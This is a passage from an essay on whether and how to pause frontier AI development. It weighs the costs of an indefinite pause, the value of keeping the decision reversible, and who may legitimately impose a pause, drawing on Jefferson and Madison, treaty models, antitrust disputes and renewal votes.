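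A commenter on the essay also found its evidence weak. Alexander linked to articles about slower scientific progress, rising costs and political intolerance, all of which have coexisted with economic growth. In another linked article, he himself argued that falling birth rates were less threatening than some people believed, and that the world's population would still be growing slightly in 2100. These trends might make the future poorer than it could have been, but they don't show that civilisation is likely to collapse.

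Alexander thought a short, carefully designed pause could make AI much safer without adding much to the danger of decline, and he still supports a global pause. He never concluded that companies should hurry because a 20% risk is better than a 50% risk. His remark therefore applies to a world that never builds advanced AI, and is a weak argument against a pause of a few years.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to develop, answered such fears most directly. He imagined telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear power station started from then on would open in the United States for 45 years. Nuclear power seemed to be the future, so that person might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, strict regulation stopped one industry while the others carried on. The economy probably grew more slowly than it would have with more nuclear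 power, but there was no catastrophe.

Heninger found other similar cases. Opposition to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, has prevented even much of the research. Strict rules have almost ended trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Medicine and climate science have continued to advance without this work. He expects other fields to keep advancing if governments stop frontier AI, and says nuclear fusion and space settlement could still make great progress. He takes Alexander's worries about disease and political decline seriously, but doesn't think any of them carries anything close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century.

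Heninger's comparison works well against predictions of collapse, but less well against the claim that a permanent pause would forgo enormous benefits. When nuclear construction stopped, Americans could still get electricity from coal and gas. Superintelligence might speed up progress in every field at once, and nothing else available today would do that. Without it, people could be much poorer and live much shorter lives than they might have, even if their lives kept improving. Heninger also acknowledges that his cases cover about fifty years, which makes them useful evidence about a pause of a century but much weaker evidence about one of a thousand years.

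People could also keep many of AI's benefits during a pause by using existing models and approved narrow ones. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal that developers build AI tools and permanently avoid systems that combine generality, high capability and autonomy. Carlsmith agrees that such tools could provide some of what people want from superintelligence, but he expects them to fall further short than their supporters hope. He therefore sees this approach as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence, not a permanent substitute. More capable tools would reduce what people give up during a long pause, but they would also make it harder for regulators to keep those tools from developing into the general systems that the pause forbids.

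### How much a pause's reversibility is worth

Governments can lift a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can undo human extinction. Grace therefore thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and points out that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident.

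Waiting keeps both choices open, which is a strong argument for starting a pause when the danger is unclear. The same argument is weaker for continuing a pause, because lifting it later cannot help the people who died during it. It also assumes that somebody will still be willing and able to lift the pause, which may become less certain each year if the habits and institutions that Barnett and Bostrom worry about take hold.

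In the earlier example, a five-year pause lowered the risk to civilisation from AI by 5.8 percentage points and added half a point of background risk, a net reduction of 5.3 points. If never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile only if it created less than a 5.3% chance of becoming permanent. The limit would be about 11% if never building it would be half as bad as extinction, and about 53% if it would be a tenth as bad.

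Barnett's estimate of the chance of an indefinite pause isn't enough to weigh the cost of a pause that lasts too long, because most of the pauses it covers could still end. Someone who agrees with wolajacy about how bad stagnation would be needs strong assurance that a pause can be lifted, but someone who agrees with Heninger that life would keep improving without superintelligence can accept a much larger chance that the pause is never lifted.

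## Deciding who may impose a pause without an end date

Whether a pause is legitimate depends on who decides and by what procedure, while whether it is wise depends on the results. Suppose a few engineers became convinced that AI was about to kill everyone and secretly sabotaged every large data centre. They might be right, and they might save billions of lives, but nobody had given them the authority to decide for everyone else. A pause that a parliament adopts after an open debate and a fair vote is legitimate even if it is foolish.

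Legitimacy matters more as a pause gets longer. Most people accept that a minister can ground an aircraft model overnight after a crash, but they would object if the minister kept it grounded for thirty years without a vote.

### Consent that runs out

Voters accept an emergency measure because of the emergency. A pause that followed a frightening accident might continue long after researchers had found the cause and fixed it. The government could still cite the original vote, although many of the people who voted for the pause would have changed their minds.

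After several decades, many of those voters would be dead. Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not deplete it. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at a given time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force, and not of right". People live longer now, so the same calculation for the United States would give roughly 35 years.

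Later voters can elect a legislature that repeals the pause, and under American constitutional doctrine no Congress can forbid a future one to do so. Jefferson did not think the power to repeal a law made later voters free. He wrote that it would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority always got its way, and that in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent that. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts a similar argument in the first US Congress, where Elbridge Gerry warned that if a tax on imports had no expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

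In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argued that later generations can owe something for what earlier ones did for them. For example, a nation that borrows money to repel an invasion also protects its descendants, so it may fairly leave them part of the debt, as long as the burdens it passes on do not exceed the benefits. By this test, a pause that prevents humans from losing control of AI is fair to people born later, even if it makes them poorer. It becomes unfair if the danger turns out to be small, or if further delay no longer reduces it. Nobody can know at the start whether either will happen, so someone has to reapply the test as evidence comes in.

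### People who had no vote

Many of the old, ill and poor people who Bostrom thinks would gain most from early superintelligence live in countries with little influence over AI policy. The United States and China could amend Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for every member, but they have only about a fifth of the world's people, and a cancer patient in Nigeria, for example, could not vote in either country.

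How much poor countries would lose from a pause depends on when AI's benefits would otherwise have reached them. Effective HIV treatment became available in rich countries in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed it were still not getting it. If AI-designed medicines spread as slowly, people in poor countries would lose less from a short pause than its critics suggest, although the medicines would still start spreading later. Governments that impose a pause could also do more to share the benefits of existing models.

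### The charge that a pause protects American dominance

In his September essay on slowing AI, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He called for action against smuggling and China's remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Chinese critics concluded that US AI executives' calls for a slowdown were meant to keep China behind. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would slow down itself. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the American companies were still buying computing power, building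 new models and preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run counts against Ma's prediction, but Chinese opposition has continued. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" and that rules should aim at making AI systems trustworthy (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The Chinese experts whom Chen (2026) interviewed for *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* did want countries to cooperate on shared risks, so they did not reject every kind of joint restraint.

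A state newspaper and government advisers have an obvious interest in this argument, but it could still be correct, depending on how negotiators write the pause. Suppose the best American model took 100 units of compute to train and the best Chinese one took 40. If each country has to stop where it is, the gap becomes permanent. If both may go up to 100, China catches up. But export controls could deny China the chips it needs to reach that limit, which would freeze the gap again. The criticism is therefore fair if the pause comes with a chip embargo, but not if both countries can reach a common limit.

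The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons preserved an inequality between countries by recognising as nuclear powers only the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Nearly every other country joined anyway, partly because the treaty offered them help with peaceful nuclear technology and committed the five to negotiate disarmament. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. An unequal AI pause could likewise win broad consent if it offered the countries it disadvantaged enough in return, but a country with the means to build frontier AI might still refuse.

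### Why building superintelligence needs consent too

Nobody has asked the world's people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence. If a company builds it with a 5% chance of killing everyone, a farmer in Bolivia faces that chance too. He owns no shares in the company, cannot vote in the country that regulates it and has no way to opt out. Anyone who objects to a pause imposed without their consent should object even more to this risk, because being killed is worse than waiting for a benefit.

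People impose small risks on one another without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. Most of us tolerate the risk from driving because it is low, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. Superintelligence would not meet these conditions well if the risk were even a few per cent, since its builders might gain far more than anyone else and most of the people at risk would have no say over what those builders do.

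Individual consent cannot settle whether to pause frontier AI. Since 2018, American law has let people with life-threatening illnesses try some unapproved drugs, but in that case the patient who might benefit also takes the risk. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 20% chance of extinction from AI in exchange for a possible cure, but she would be accepting it for all the healthy people as well. Somebody therefore has to decide for everyone whether to build or wait.

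Supporters of a pause add that waiting lets later generations decide whether to build superintelligence, while building it now may take that choice away. Jefferson's principle supports them on this point, because a generation that caused human extinction or lost control of the future to machines would have used up what belonged to its successors.

### Where this asymmetry weakens

People in the future have a real choice about a pause only if they can lift it, and if lifting it requires unanimity, one government can keep it in place for everyone. Even then, a pause is easier to reverse than extinction, because voters can replace that government and countries can leave a treaty. This advantage is much smaller if building frontier AI would probably lead to a bad world that people could later improve. It could disappear if maintaining the pause required a worldwide police state that nobody could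 remove.

The choice also stays open to humanity, but not to the people who die during the pause. At today's death rate, around 600 million people would die during a ten-year pause, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. A supporter of the pause can answer that failing to save people is less serious than killing them. This is only a partial answer, because a government that imposes a pause also forbids others to build what might save them. Drug regulators do the same when they keep an untested medicine off the market, and few people consider that illegitimate. But patients expect the regulator to examine the evidence and reach a decision, and people at risk of dying during a pause have a similar claim to regular review.

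The strength of the argument depends on what the pause stops. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day, so releasing a somewhat stronger model is often reversible, but losing control of a superintelligence would not be. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so it is reasonable to stop some distance before it. But the further below superintelligence governments set the limit, the less they can justify it by saying that the next step would be irreversible.

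The asymmetry also gives no basis for deciding when to resume. Waiting another year would keep the choice open in the thirtieth year just as in the first, so anyone relying on this argument alone would never build. Someone needs the authority to decide that people have waited long enough.

### Companies, one government or many

| Who imposes the pause | Whose consent it has | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
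| Several companies acting together | Their executives and, indirectly, their shareholders | Any of the companies by leaving, or a court |
| One government | Its own voters, if it is a democracy. American voters represent about 4% of the world's people | A later legislature, or the executive if it acted alone |
| A treaty among major powers | The governments that sign | The members by agreement, or one member by leaving |
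| A near-universal treaty | Nearly all governments, though not necessarily their people | A large majority of members. One departure might change little |

A single company needs nobody's permission to stop training its own models, but an agreement between competitors can be challenged in court. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying customers nationwide.

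They object to a private agreement among rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if such agreements controlled its safety. So his complaint is mainly about who decides, and someone who wants a much longer pause could share it.

The companies can argue that publicly supporting an essay is not an agreement. If a court finds that they did agree, good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

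Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

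Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies later sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives companies several ways to work together on safety.

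An antitrust exemption would let companies legally pause together, but they would still decide how long the pause lasted. Congress could give the pause a better claim to public consent by setting the limits itself, or by granting an exemption that covers only specific safety measures and expires on a set date.

A national legislature has the clearest authority over companies in its own country, because it already decides which dangerous products they may make. An order from the executive alone carries less authority. The Commerce Department stopped access to Anthropic's models in June without a vote in Congress. Such an order may be acceptable for twenty days, but it would be a poor basis for a pause that lasts decades.

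A treaty among major powers can cover most frontier development, but under international law it cannot bind countries that have not agreed to it. Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose stopping non-members from building superintelligence. Members could defend this as self-protection, just as a town might stop its neighbour from building a dam that could burst and flood it. Self-protection is a good reason to stop a dangerous project anywhere, but it doesn't justify letting two governments decide how everyone else may use safer AI.

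A near-universal treaty would meet that objection better, but it would take much longer to set up. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took another four years to come into force. Such a treaty would also be the hardest to change, since its members would need broad agreement to relax it.

Wider consent tends to make a pause harder to reverse. One way to manage this is to require more consent as the pause gets longer. A government could stop training for a few months on its own authority, continue for a year or two only if its legislature approved, and go beyond that only under a treaty that gave other countries a real say. If those countries refused to join, the government would have to let training resume or find another justification, which would make a long pause less likely.

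### Whether renewal votes supply the missing consent

Legislators can renew consent by voting again. The US Constitution requires this for the army, which Congress cannot fund for more than two years at a time. As Gersen recounts, Alexander Hamilton defended the rule because it would make legislators reconsider the army and vote on it "in the face of their constituents". Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to warn the public. The army has survived more than two centuries of such votes, so a policy that needs renewal can still last.

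Gersen thinks legislators should normally choose temporary laws for newly recognised risks. People often overestimate a risk just after a vivid event, but waiting for them to calm down may be politically impossible, and the danger may be real. A temporary law lets legislators act immediately without committing the country for decades to a judgement made in fear. It is most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong and better evidence will arrive later. Both are true of an AI pause, since experts disagree widely about the danger and the evidence keeps changing as new models appear.

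But legislators may ignore the evidence. Gersen describes a tax credit meant to encourage hiring, which Congress extended and then made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect. Congress let another tax break expire in 1992, and Gersen finds that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm. Kysar (2011), who studied temporary legislation, doubts that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

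In theory, repeated votes also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish dishonesty at the next vote. Gersen examined this using a terrorism insurance law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. Insurers presented terrorism as unusually hard to insure, but their earlier requests for similar government help with natural disasters got little attention at the hearings. Gersen admits that this case counts against part of his theory. AI companies know far more about their models than legislators do, so legislators voting on whether to renew a pause would need evidence from independent evaluators.

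An expiry date also affects what companies do during a pause. Gersen points out that they may avoid costly changes if they expect a law to lapse. A laboratory that expected a two-year pause to end on time would keep its chips and researchers ready, which would preserve the overhang. Other effects of a temporary law could be more welcome. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) treats such laws as a kind of nudge whose effects can outlast them. Laboratories that became used to outside testing during a pause might continue it afterwards.

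Madison thought forced renewal could be dangerous. He expected that if property laws lapsed every 19 years, people would struggle violently over what should replace them, and the uncertainty beforehand would discourage work and investment. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. Jefferson's proposal is safest for laws whose lapse would change little. Madison's warning applies more to an AI pause every year, because the growing overhang makes a sudden end more dangerous. But the need for a new vote also grows, because the original consent gets older.

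Legislators could reduce this conflict by writing the law so that, if a renewal fails, the limit on training compute rises in steps over several years instead of disappearing overnight. Opponents could then end the prohibition without releasing the whole overhang at once, provided that rival countries followed the same schedule. Five-year terms would give new voters a say fairly soon after they came of age and leave enough time between votes for research.

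Regular votes would not help people who cannot vote, such as patients abroad and citizens of countries outside the treaty. Treaty members could give those countries seats on the body that reviews the pause and guarantee them access to approved medical models. Neither measure would amount to consent, but the seats would at least let countries harmed by waiting argue to the decision-makers for ending the pause.
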